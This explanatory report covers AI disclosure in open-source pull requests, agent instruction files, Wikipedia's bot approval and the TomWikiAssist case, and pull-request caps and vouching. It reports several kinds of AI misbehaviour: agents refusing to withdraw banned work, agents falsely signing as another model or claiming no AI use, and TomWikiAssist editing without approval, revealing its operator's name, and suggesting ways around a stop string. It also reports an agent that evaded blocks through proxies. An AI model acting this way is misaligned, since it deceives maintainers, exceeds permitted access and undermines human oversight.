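Suppose that 50 of 100 pull requests involve AI. If contributors disclose this in 90% of those cases, 45 requests carry a disclosure and only five of the other 55 (9%) involve AI, so a reviewer can largely assume that a request without a disclosure was made without AI. If they disclose it in just 14% of cases, seven requests carry a disclosure and 43 of the other 93 (46%) involve AI, which is close to the 50% among all requests.

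Contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation than human ones. Contributors who disclose AI use can therefore expect a harder review, while those who hide it often risk only a closed pull request. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, tries to reverse this incentive. It promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect that the contributor concealed it. This should deter regular contributors, who would lose their standing in the project, but it has little effect on the operator of an agent that is already working on another repository.

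Asking contributors to disclose AI use seems to increase disclosure. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 AI policies and their effects and, according to Hora and colleagues, found that disclosure increased in projects that adopted one. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure, with 11 quantum computing projects, three of which do. In the median Python project, 4.56% of the pull requests from 2026 included a disclosure, against 0.43% in the median quantum project. Other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap, and both rates are lower bounds on actual AI use.

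Disclosures can increase without more people being candid. Some coding tools add a credit line automatically, so a tag may reflect a default setting. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools and found that the choice of tool was the strongest predictor of explicit credit. The rate was highest among Claude users, at 80.5%. A single person can also produce most of a project's disclosures. In one project in the quantum study, half of the commits made in 2026 carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

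Disclosure is still useful when contributors mean to comply. Reviewers know to check for a model's typical mistakes, and the project has a record in case a licensing problem comes up years later. A disclosure rule is also easier to enforce than a quality standard. Two developers can argue for hours about whether a patch is good enough, but there is little to dispute when a contributor ticked "no AI used" and left the model's signature in the commit.

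### Files that tell agents what to do

An agent can follow a rule only if its model receives it. Many projects now keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of their repository, and popular coding tools load one or both when a session starts. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of the 22,854 popular, active repositories it checked in October.

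The files mostly explain how to build the software, how to name things and which tests to run. Some also include contribution rules, which do not always favour disclosing AI use. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting AI there, about twice as many as require it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often require disclosure than prohibit it. A commit that doesn't credit AI can therefore come from an agent following the project's rules.

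Agents follow such files unevenly. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote small programs to check whether agents' commits in 268 repositories complied with each project's instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Maintainers can therefore only find out whether agents follow a new instruction by checking.

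### What happens when an agent meets a ban

If the calendar library with the leap-day bug bans autonomous contributions in its contributing guide or on its website, an unattended agent that sets out to fix the bug will probably never see the ban. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents real issues from 49 repositories with AI rules. When the software had not loaded the rule automatically, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. They went straight to fixing the bug and preparing a pull request. The maintainer still has to recognise and close that pull request.

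The maintainers could move the ban into AGENTS.md so the agent sees it at the start. The researchers tested this by quoting the relevant rule in that file. In another version of the test, they let the agent finish and then sent it one message naming the rule it had broken.

| What the rule asks | Complied unaided | Complied with rule quoted | Complied after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
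| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The ranges cover the four agents. They could usually add a disclosure or run a test when someone pointed out the omission, but they rarely withdrew finished work. GPT-5.5 was the best at running checks and disclosing AI use unaided, yet it kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the researchers asked it to withdraw. Agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's model falsely signed work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. The researchers suggest that the software running the agent should fill in the model's name, since it already has that information.

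These results come from about 30 runs per agent for most rules and only nine or ten for the rule about leaving a step to a person. Newer models may behave differently. A user had also told the agents to fix the issue, so obeying the ban meant not doing what the user asked. An unattended agent faces the same conflict. The operator of the matplotlib agent had told it to open pull requests and not to stand down, so to obey a ban it would have had to put a stranger's file ahead of both instructions. Agents also shouldn't obey everything they read in a repository, because attackers can plant instructions there, as visitors to the matplotlib thread tried to do.

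When an agent does obey a project's rules, maintainers can save a lot of time. The llama.cpp project, which develops a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tells fully autonomous agents to stop and to update their memory so that they exclude the project in future. An OpenClaw agent could write this into its memory file. Its later scheduled jobs would then skip the repository, and maintainers would have no pull requests from it to read. But the note would keep away only one operator's agent, and only while it stayed in that agent's memory.

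Apache's draft relies on similar instructions. It tells agents not to publish anything, approve their own work or sign off as the contributor, and to stop if they cannot follow a rule. It also warns projects not to make agents certify facts they cannot establish. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message has not checked anything, and may mislead later readers.

The instruction not to publish also has a legal purpose. Under an EU AI Act rule that took effect on 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public must say that AI generated it. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility. Release notes and security advisories could fall under this rule, so Apache wants agents to leave them as drafts for someone to approve.

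According to the draft, telling an agent not to post stops it from posting. Tests by Yang and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since no agent left a step reserved for humans to a person without being corrected. An Apache project can at least withhold publishing rights from agents its own members run, but it has no such control over an outsider's agent, which already has everything it needs to open a pull request.

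### A manifest for agents and reviewers

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more structured file, the Agent Governance Manifest. A project would use it to set out which parts of the code are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs, and what must happen before a maintainer decides. The calendar library's maintainers, for example, might class date calculations as high-risk and ask for tests covering several leap years. An agent would prepare this evidence along with the patch, and its user would confirm both and take responsibility for them. The reviewer would see what was still missing before reading the code.

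Gao and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found none with a complete arrangement of this sort. They then gave 15 people review tasks with and without material based on the manifest. Participants identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 tasks with the material and 15 of 37 without it. This mainly shows that reviewers find information more easily when it is set out for them. In a separate trial, another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 packages, of which 41 passed a strict format check.

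Both trials involved people who had agreed to use the manifest. For them, it could make a project's expectations clearer and move some of the checking from the reviewer to the contributor. But an operator who doesn't supervise an agent could skip the confirmation or let the agent fill it in, and the maintainer would then receive a completed package that nobody had read.

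## How Wikipedia approves bots, and how the system met AI agents

English Wikipedia has had bots since 2002. These programs edit through their own accounts, usually to do simple, repetitive jobs such as repairing broken links. A person can edit most articles without asking anyone, but a bot's operator first needs bot approval, which volunteers grant to a named account for a stated task.

According to Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in 2024, bots are treated more strictly than people because they can edit far faster, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption. An edit to an article also usually appears as soon as the editor saves it, whereas a pull request doesn't change the code until a maintainer merges it. Wikipedia therefore checks a bot before it starts work.

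### From request to bot flag

Suppose an experienced editor has written a program that finds dead links in articles' references and adds links to archived copies. To run it on Wikipedia, the editor goes through these steps:

1. The editor registers a separate account for the bot, with a name that makes clear it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot". The account's user page identifies the operator and describes the task, how fast the bot edits, and whether it runs unattended.
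2. The editor files a public request for approval. It states precisely what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want this done. The operator must be in good standing and have experience of the kind of work the bot will do.
3. Anyone can comment or ask questions. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, whose members are technically skilled editors approved by the community, then usually authorises a short trial.
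4. The operator supervises the trial, reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. The group can extend the trial if problems appear.
5. The group approves or declines the task. If it approves, a bureaucrat (an editor who can grant certain account rights) gives the account the "bot" flag. The site's software then relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
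6. If the bot does anything outside its approved task, administrators can block it and the operator may face sanctions.

The group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks from trusted operators without a trial, and can quickly decline requests that editors have often refused before. Small repairs to a bot don't need fresh approval, but a completely new task usually does. Operators can test a bot on practice pages or their own user pages without approval. Approval expires if neither the bot nor its operator is active on the site for two years.

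An editor called Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence. A licence does not allow anyone to speed, and someone who drives well without one can still get into trouble. An administrator can therefore block an unapproved bot without first showing that its edits were bad.

The operator of a bot that can delete pages or block users must already be an administrator, so nobody can use a bot to gain powers that the community has not given them personally. A software project could likewise give merge rights only to agents whose operators already have them. Wikipedia also requires the operators of these bots to show the code to any administrator or member of the approvals group who asks.

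### What the main rules prevent

By convention, a bot makes at most 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. If checking an edit takes 15 seconds, five people would have to work without a break to keep up with a bot at that rate. Under the policy, operators should therefore run all but the most urgent tasks slowly enough for others to review the edits when necessary. Bots without a flag should go slower, since their edits fill the watchlists that people use to follow changes to articles.

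Operators have to repair any damage their bots do. Without this rule, an operator could save an hour by skipping a test and leave other volunteers to undo thousands of edits. Operators must also make sure that anyone who questions an edit gets a prompt, civil reply, which should not come from the bot's account. This puts the person complaining in touch with somebody who can change or stop the program.

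The policy generally prohibits unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections. A bot that changes 10,000 spellings with 99% accuracy adds 100 errors to the encyclopedia, perhaps by altering deliberate misspellings in quotations. The group can make an exception if the operator shows that there will be no false positives, or if the community accepts a known error rate, as it has for bots that revert vandalism.

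Bots should not usually make changes that affect only an article's underlying code either, because such edits clutter its history and are not worth the time spent reviewing them. This reasoning is close to LLVM's test for extractive contributions.

High-speed editing by a person using semi-automated tools may also count as bot editing. A thousand careless changes take the same work to clean up whether a program made them or a person clicked "save" each time. The rule also means administrators don't have to prove that a program was in control, but it applies only when the editing is fast or extensive enough to look like a bot's.

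### How well approval has worked

Early bots created articles as well as tidying them up. In 2002, one called rambot turned census data into short articles on American towns, cities and counties, and it started the vast majority of Wikipedia's articles on those places. By 2013, Lsjbot had created about a million short articles across several language editions. English Wikipedia now requires approval for creating pages on a large scale. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion that it mean more than 25 or 50 pages.

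Some early operators treated their bots as members of the community, and people argued about a bot's standing on Wikipedia long before language models could take part in the arguments. *Critical Point of View* (Lovink and Tkacz, 2011), a collection of essays on Wikipedia, describes an operator called Tawker whose bot had a nomination statement. When another editor deleted the statement, Tawker restored it and passionately defended the bot's right to have one.

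Editors have sometimes objected to bots that had been approved. In late 2006, HagermanBot began signing comments that people had left unsigned, with the approvals group's permission. Some editors resented having a program alter their comments, and its operator added a way to opt out. The policy now warns that when a few people agree on something on a quiet page, it often causes controversy once others notice, and operators often have to advertise their requests more widely.

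Researchers disagree about how well approved bots work together. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues studied bots' edits from 2001 to 2010 and found pairs that kept undoing each other's work, sometimes for years. Many of these reversals involved links between language editions, and these stopped in 2013, after Wikipedia changed how such links worked. Geiger and Halfaker then examined the context of the reversals and concluded that most were routine maintenance, not conflict. For example, one bot may update a link that another bot added correctly years before. Neither study compared Wikipedia with a similar site that had no approval process, so they don't show how much harm approval prevents. Both studies also concern bots that follow fixed rules rather than AI agents.

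### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the most complete report on the case, describes that article as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

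Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. One of them, SecretSpectre, left a standard warning. The account replied that it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page. In *Being Flagged* (Tom, 2026), a post on its blog, the agent conceded that it should have disclosed this from the start. It claimed to check every citation against scholarly databases but admitted smaller mistakes, such as wrong years. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude. The Wikipedian names OpenClaw as its software framework, but the agent named NanoClaw.

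The agent also admitted that it had not applied for bot approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent described this as a plausible interpretation of the rules. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the policy, which requires approval for any bot that edits pages outside its operator's own space. Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

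Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where other editors leave them messages. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what it was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered at length and gave what it said was the operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and editors could not tell who was responsible for the disclosure or whether the name was right.

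Editors also posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding. The Wikipedian reports that the string stopped the agent the first time but not the second, and that an editor found signs on GitHub that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports only that the string didn't work.

After the second attempt, the agent posted a complaint on its talk page accusing an editor of incivility for using "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for posting the string. It also called requests for its operator's identity a personal attack. The block kept it from filing the complaint on the noticeboard for such disputes, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file it there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

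The agent continued on its blog. In *The Interrogation* (Tom, 2026), dated 12 March, it called the block "Fair" but objected that editors had asked who controlled it and had barely discussed its edits. The post did not mention the agent's own complaint. The security company Malwarebytes reported that the agent also wrote about the string on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and suggested ways around it. The posts named and criticised editors but were much milder than the matplotlib agent's attack on Shambaugh.

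### What the operator had asked for

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial technology company. Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. According to Malwarebytes, he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent wrote that Jacobs set a general direction, that it chose the articles, and that nobody reviewed its edits before they appeared.

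Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' use of the string and their attempts to identify the operator. According to Gizmodo, he also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence that an agent will protest unprompted when a community blocks it. If the agent followed the rule on its blog, *Tom's Notes*, that every post stays in draft for at least 24 to 48 hours, Jacobs also had time to read the posts before they were published. It is unclear from the reported remark whether he also suggested the complaint on the talk page.

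The agent's account of its own activity is too unreliable to fill the gaps. It wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" when it was flagged, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the week editors flagged it. It also said it edited "at scale", but The Wikipedian found that it edited at a human editor's pace and volume.

In an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), Jacobs said that people seemed "disoriented and terrified" and that he was trying to empathise. The same agent may also have sent a pull request to the maintainers of a software project, since a post on its blog is titled "PR #74 Post-Mortem: What I Got Wrong Contributing to Chessguessr".

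### Agents that edit at human speed

Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so its speed would never attract attention. TomWikiAssist needed approval at any speed, but the requirement didn't help anyone find it. Volunteers noticed it because of its prose, and an agent with a less recognisable writing style might have continued for much longer.

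An application from Jacobs would almost certainly have failed. Others could not have assessed the task "Contribute to articles you find interesting" in advance, because the agent decides what the task covers. Writing an article also consists almost entirely of context-dependent decisions, which unsupervised bots may not make. A trial of five articles would have shown whether those five were good, but the next article might have falsely accused a living person.

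The policy's rule on communication would have changed the dispute more than its limits on editing would have. Under that rule, Jacobs would have answered the editors' questions from his own account, and the agent would not have replied. Editors could have asked him what he had told the agent to do, and the agent would have had no reason to file a complaint. Software projects could adopt this rule without the rest of the approval system. At matplotlib, it would have required the operator to reply to Shambaugh, but it could not have stopped the agent from publishing on its own site.

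Applying would not have required Jacobs to publish his legal name either. The policy requires the bot's page to identify the operator's Wikipedia account, which may be under a pseudonym. A pseudonymous operator still has a reason to keep promises if the account has years of work behind it that they would not want to lose, but a new account gives no such assurance. The editor who asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn profiles was looking for a substitute for that history.

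Within days, on 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was less open than the first. It was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, making it harder to trace or block. It stopped editing and administrators blocked it. Nobody has publicly established whether an agent or a person ran the account.

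ForkLog reports that Lebleu thought Wikipedia had been lucky that TomWikiAssist worked openly, since other agents have a reason to hide. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Wikimedia said in October that OpenAI's agents had also made unauthorised edits to its wikis. One editor in the February thread argued that a real agent and a person pretending to be one should get the same response. That holds for blocks, which require only evidence of what the account did, but a bot can't be approved unless its operator comes forward.

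### The guideline on language models

Wikipedia's rules on AI text were narrow when TomWikiAssist arrived. In February 2026, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, the site had no single policy on AI because its existing content rules covered many of the problems. Its AI guideline of 24 November 2025, as quoted by Willison (2025), said only that language models should not "generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". TomWikiAssist went against this guideline by writing new articles, but not by editing existing ones.

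On 20 March 2026, editors replaced that guideline with a general ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (quoted in Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). They may also use a model to help translate articles from other Wikipedias into English (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, 2026).

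The vote on the guideline was probably 40 to 2, the count given by both IBTimes UK and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) mentions "more than 40 editors", which fits that count. Wikipedia decides such questions by consensus, in which arguments count as well as numbers, but the margin left little doubt about the outcome.

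Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that it addressed problems with both people and agents, and that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Beutler Ink reports that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the change. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors were already dealing with a growing number of reports about AI text and "were being overwhelmed". People who had been cautiously optimistic about AI had also become worried.

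Some support for the guideline did not depend on how accurate the models were. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content. David Lovett, another experienced editor, thought the guideline was still too lenient. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales gave a more practical reason for keeping AI from editing articles directly. Newer models invent facts less often, but Wales still considered the problem "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. The ban remained in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

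English Wikipedia does not seem to have adopted a separate rule for autonomous agents. An agent that writes articles breaks both the guideline and the bot policy. An agent that only repairs links might not break the guideline, because it generates no article text, but it would still need approval as a bot.

Another Wikipedia guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, was in place by June and reduces the work of cleaning up after agents. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, others may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely AI-generated, and if the person has been blocked, they must have had time to appeal. Anyone who removes text this way should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite other editors to restore the text if they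 will take responsibility for it.

Some accurate work will disappear as a result, but nobody has to read everything to find the errors. Only people who want a particular passage need to check it. Software maintainers could do the same with an account that has sent 30 unreviewed patches. They would close all 30, explain why, and let any established contributor adopt one and take responsibility for it.

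### An approval request for a documentation agent

The calendar library from the earlier examples has 200 dead links in its documentation. A regular contributor offers to run an agent that will find where each page has moved and propose the new address. A request modelled on Wikipedia's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | "calendar-links-bot", which does nothing else |
| Operator | A contributor with 12 merged patches, whose own account the bot's profile names |
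| Task | Replace dead links in the documentation folder and change no other text or code |
| Evidence of consensus | An issue in which two maintainers said they wanted this |
| Rate | One open pull request at a time, with at most ten links |
| Questions | The operator replies within three days and the agent posts no comments |
| Trial | Three pull requests with 30 links, all checked by the operator first |
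| Stopping | Maintainers can switch the agent off in a settings file or block its account |
| Changes | A new model or new instructions require another trial |

Suppose maintainers spend 120 minutes discussing the request, checking the trial and deciding. Afterwards they can review each pull request in 10 minutes instead of 30, because they know what it should contain. After six pull requests, they have saved as much time as the approval took (120 ÷ 20). The remaining 170 links need 17 pull requests, so the team saves 340 minutes of reviewing for the 120 it spent on approval.

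The trial would probably catch an agent that often makes mistakes, but could easily miss one that makes them occasionally. An agent that gets one link in ten wrong has a 4% chance of getting all 30 right (0.9 to the power of 30), while one that gets one in fifty wrong has a 55% chance. Maintainers would therefore still have to check an approved agent's later work, at least by opening a sample of the links.

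Wikipedia might not let such an agent run unsupervised, because deciding whether a new page replaces an old one takes judgement. A software project can be more flexible, since a maintainer sees the change before users do. But the project then doesn't get the full benefit of a bot flag, which spares people from looking at every edit. The nearest equivalent in software would be merging the agent's pull requests automatically. That might be reasonable for links in documentation but would be dangerous for code, because an attacker could behave well during the trial and add something harmful later, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.

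The request also makes violations easy to spot. If the account opens a second pull request or edits a line of code, maintainers can close the submission without judging its quality. They can close an unapproved agent's work just as quickly, if they recognise it as an agent's.

### Open-ended tasks and changing models

Maintainers can assess link repair in advance, but not an open-ended task such as the matplotlib agent's search for bugs to fix. After seeing thirty good fixes to error messages, they would still know little about how the agent would change a leap-year calculation. A project could approve narrower parts of the work, such as adding missing tests to one module, but many operators use agents so that they don't have to specify each job.

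A conventional bot generally behaves the same way until somebody changes its code, so a successful trial is a fair guide to its later work. An agent's behavior can change even if its code stays the same, because the model's provider may update it, the operator may switch to another model, and the agent's instructions and memory change over time.

The project could require operators to name the model and report changes, as in the calendar library's request, but it usually has no way to verify what they report. Requiring another trial after every change could also take more time than the approval saves. If the model changed every two months and each trial took 60 minutes to check, the trials would take 360 minutes a year, more than the 340 minutes of reviewing that the approval saved on the calendar library's links.

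Limits that maintainers can enforce themselves are more reliable than a trial, which provides evidence only about the set-up tested. Maintainers can see how many pull requests an account has open and which folders it has changed, so they can enforce limits on both, whatever model the agent uses.

### Who would review the requests

All of English Wikipedia's bots work on one site, under one policy and one approvals group. Open-source software has many thousands of separate projects, and each would have to decide for itself whether to approve an agent. Suppose an agent sends one patch to each of 20 projects. At two hours per approval, the projects would spend 40 hours assessing the agent, while reviewing the 20 patches at half an hour each would take only 10 hours. Approval therefore suits an agent that will work repeatedly for one project, but not one that sends single patches to many.

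Projects could save time by sharing the work of reviewing agents. English Wikipedia also admits global bots, which have approval to work across Wikimedia's sites, if they meet local requirements. Similarly, a central group could check an agent's operator, account and safeguards once, and each project could then decide whether it wanted the task. If the central check took 90 minutes and each of 20 projects needed ten minutes, the total would be 290 minutes instead of 2,400. The projects would have to trust the group's judgement and would still have to review the code.

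A large foundation such as Apache could appoint such a group for its own projects. GitHub could cover far more projects, but it sells coding agents, so some maintainers might doubt that it would be strict. A project with one or two volunteers would have to use somebody else's approvals or refuse agents, because the volunteers who would assess the requests already cannot keep up with the pull requests.

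Wikipedia can find volunteers to review bot requests partly because the bots do jobs that other editors want done, and operators have to show this before they start. If a software community set up a similar group, ten volunteers giving an hour a week each could decide five requests a week, at two hours per request. That might be enough for regular contributors who want help with maintenance, but it would not be enough if every operator who now sends unsolicited patches applied. Most of those operators have little reason to apply while projects still review work from unapproved agents.

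## Limits on who may submit and how much

Volunteers spend time assessing an agent even when they reject it. A project can save that time by limiting what any outsider, human or program, may send. Maintainers can apply such a limit without having to recognise agents, but it also restricts people.

### GitHub's cap on open pull requests

Since 17 June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers cap the number of pull requests that each user without write access may have open in a repository. A user who reaches the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Drafts don't count. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which lets them exceed the cap without giving them write access. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's cap, according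 to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

Maintainers can cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000, Choinière told other developers of the mapping software GRASS in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026). Choinière left the bypass list empty, exempting no one, so that the cap would still apply to someone who hijacked a close collaborator's account. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

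DataFusion allows outsiders three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. According to Lamb, contributors now have to decide which of their changes matter most and explain why, and this helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. The account that opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours would have had to hold back nine. An operator can let the agent choose which changes to submit, though, so a cap doesn't guarantee that a person has looked at the work.

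The maintainers GitHub quotes like the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a framework for building agents, credits it with making the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid says that Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, already had trouble with enthusiastic users sending many near-identical pull requests before AI made the problem worse. OpenClaw's own maintainers receive so many pull requests that they had to build bots to fight spam. GitHub gives no before-and-after figures for any of these projects.

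DataFusion's backlog was still growing in December, after the cap. The team also moved its tests, declined work from unsupervised agents and closed neglected pull requests more readily, so nobody can isolate the cap's effect. The backlog might have grown faster without it.

A cap on each account can't limit the total when the number of accounts is growing, as it was at DataFusion. With a cap of three, 67 new accounts can add 200 pull requests. Raskin found a similar pattern in 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. These came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had opened one, although one account had opened 52. Even a lifetime limit of one per account across all 76 repositories would have stopped only 712, or 40%. A cap of three open at a time in each repository would have stopped far fewer.

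### How many accounts it takes to defeat a cap

Suppose an operator wants to send *s* pull requests a day to one project, and each stays open for *T* days. About *s* × *T* will be open at any time. If the cap is *c* per account, the operator needs

*s* × *T* ÷ *c*

accounts, rounded up. For ten pull requests a day, the numbers are:

| Time each pull request stays open | Cap of 1 | Cap of 3 | Cap of 10 |
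|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 accounts | 1 account | 1 account |
| 3 days | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 14 days | 140 | 47 | 14 |

Closing pull requests quickly weakens the cap. If maintainers close each one after six and a half hours, the median for flagged pull requests in Raskin's data, a single account with a cap of three could send 11 a day. The sender can also close an old pull request to make room for a new one. To make the cap work against a persistent sender, maintainers therefore have to either block the account as well or leave its unwanted pull requests open.

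Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Running 47 accounts would be tedious for a hobbyist but manageable for someone with a strong motive. Many operators don't need extra accounts because they send only a few patches to each of many projects. One account can open a pull request in each of 500 repositories without reaching any project's cap. GitHub concedes that the cap "does nothing" in this case and is exploring controls that work across repositories.

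Productive newcomers are the most likely to hit a cap by accident. If the cap is three, a contributor with three good patches waiting for review cannot send a fourth, even though the maintainers caused the delay. Reviewers usually prefer several small changes to one large one, but a cap gives contributors a reason to combine them. Keeping work in drafts helps only until it is ready for review.

A project can limit the kind of work contributors submit as well as the amount. The developers of the Godot game engine announced in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (Godot Foundation, 2026) that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission before proposing a new feature or restructuring much of the code. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve documentation, which teaches them the code and usually gives reviewers less to check. The foundation wanted to deter low-effort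 work without losing future maintainers.

### Exemptions and reputation farming

On 28 October, GitHub added automatic exemptions from the cap. Maintainers can exempt accounts above a certain age or with a certain number of merged pull requests in the repository. Meeting either rule is enough, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026). The exemptions save maintainers from listing every trusted contributor by hand, but operators can also set out to qualify for them. An operator can register an account today and wait until it is old enough, after which that one account could do the work of the 47 accounts in the table.

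Some existing accounts would be exempt from a cap by accident. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), a maintainer describes three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections, and the account that submitted them had been almost inactive since late 2018. A rule based on account age would have exempted this account. If Neil had merged all three pull requests, a rule based on the number of merged contributions might have exempted it too.

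Neil closed the three typo fixes without comment, although they were correct. Neil argues that contributions are "a kind of currency" because GitHub displays them on profiles that recruiters read. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues likewise blames a difficult job market for people who "farm GitHub contributions for resumes". Neil inferred this motive from how trivial the corrections were, and may have been wrong. Correcting a typo was a common way to make a first contribution long before AI, and a nervous beginner might have sent the same three patches.

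Merged work in the same repository is better evidence than account age, since a maintainer must have accepted it. But each small patch that an operator sends to earn the exemption takes up review time, and four spelling corrections count for more than one difficult bug fix. Some developers have asked GitHub to let people open a pull request if a maintainer has assigned them an issue. GitHub said it could explore this, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). This would be harder for an operator to exploit, because a maintainer would have to agree to the work beforehand. However, maintainers would have to answer requests for assignment, and one mentor told colleagues that their project had stopped assigning issues because of the volume of AI-generated work.

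### Vouching

Under a vouching system, a newcomer may contribute only after someone the project already trusts vouches for them. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote software for this called *Vouch*. It is built around a text file with one account name per line.

If the calendar library from the earlier examples adopted it, the software would check the file when a stranger opened a pull request. If the stranger's name was missing, the software could close the pull request at once. The stranger would then introduce themselves in a discussion, and a satisfied maintainer would reply "vouch", prompting the software to add the name to the file. A maintainer could also reply "denounce", optionally with a reason, and the software would put a minus sign before the name and block the account. A project that finds this too strict can let everyone submit except people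 it has denounced.

Ghostty requires a maintainer to vouch for new contributors before their first pull request, and they need no further approval after that. This stops an agent that sends a patch and moves on, without anyone having to read the patch. Maintainers do have to read introductions, but if each took three minutes, 40 a week would take two hours. Reviewing 40 patches at half an hour each would take 20 hours.

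An agent can also write an introduction, and a maintainer may learn no more from a polished one than from a polished patch. Vouching still slows the operator down, because the agent has to apply to each project separately and wait for a person to answer.

Programmers have used similar schemes for decades. In the web of trust around the encryption program PGP in the 1990s, people signed each other's keys after checking who owned them. A signature confirmed someone's identity but not whether they could program. With Vouch, by contrast, a maintainer can vouch for an account without knowing who owns it. The Linux distribution Debian checks both identity and skill before making someone a full developer, but that status includes the right to upload software, which a vouched contributor doesn't get. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, admits people by invitation and publishes who invited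 whom, so moderators can trace several bad accounts to the member who invited them.

Advogato, a community site that Raph Levien launched in 1999, defended against fake accounts that vouched for one another. Members certified each other's standing as developers. The site's software started from a few trusted people and passed a limited amount of trust along each certificate. Fake accounts could certify one another freely, but they had to share whatever trust genuine members had given them by mistake. The damage therefore depended on how many genuine members made this mistake, not on the number of fakes.

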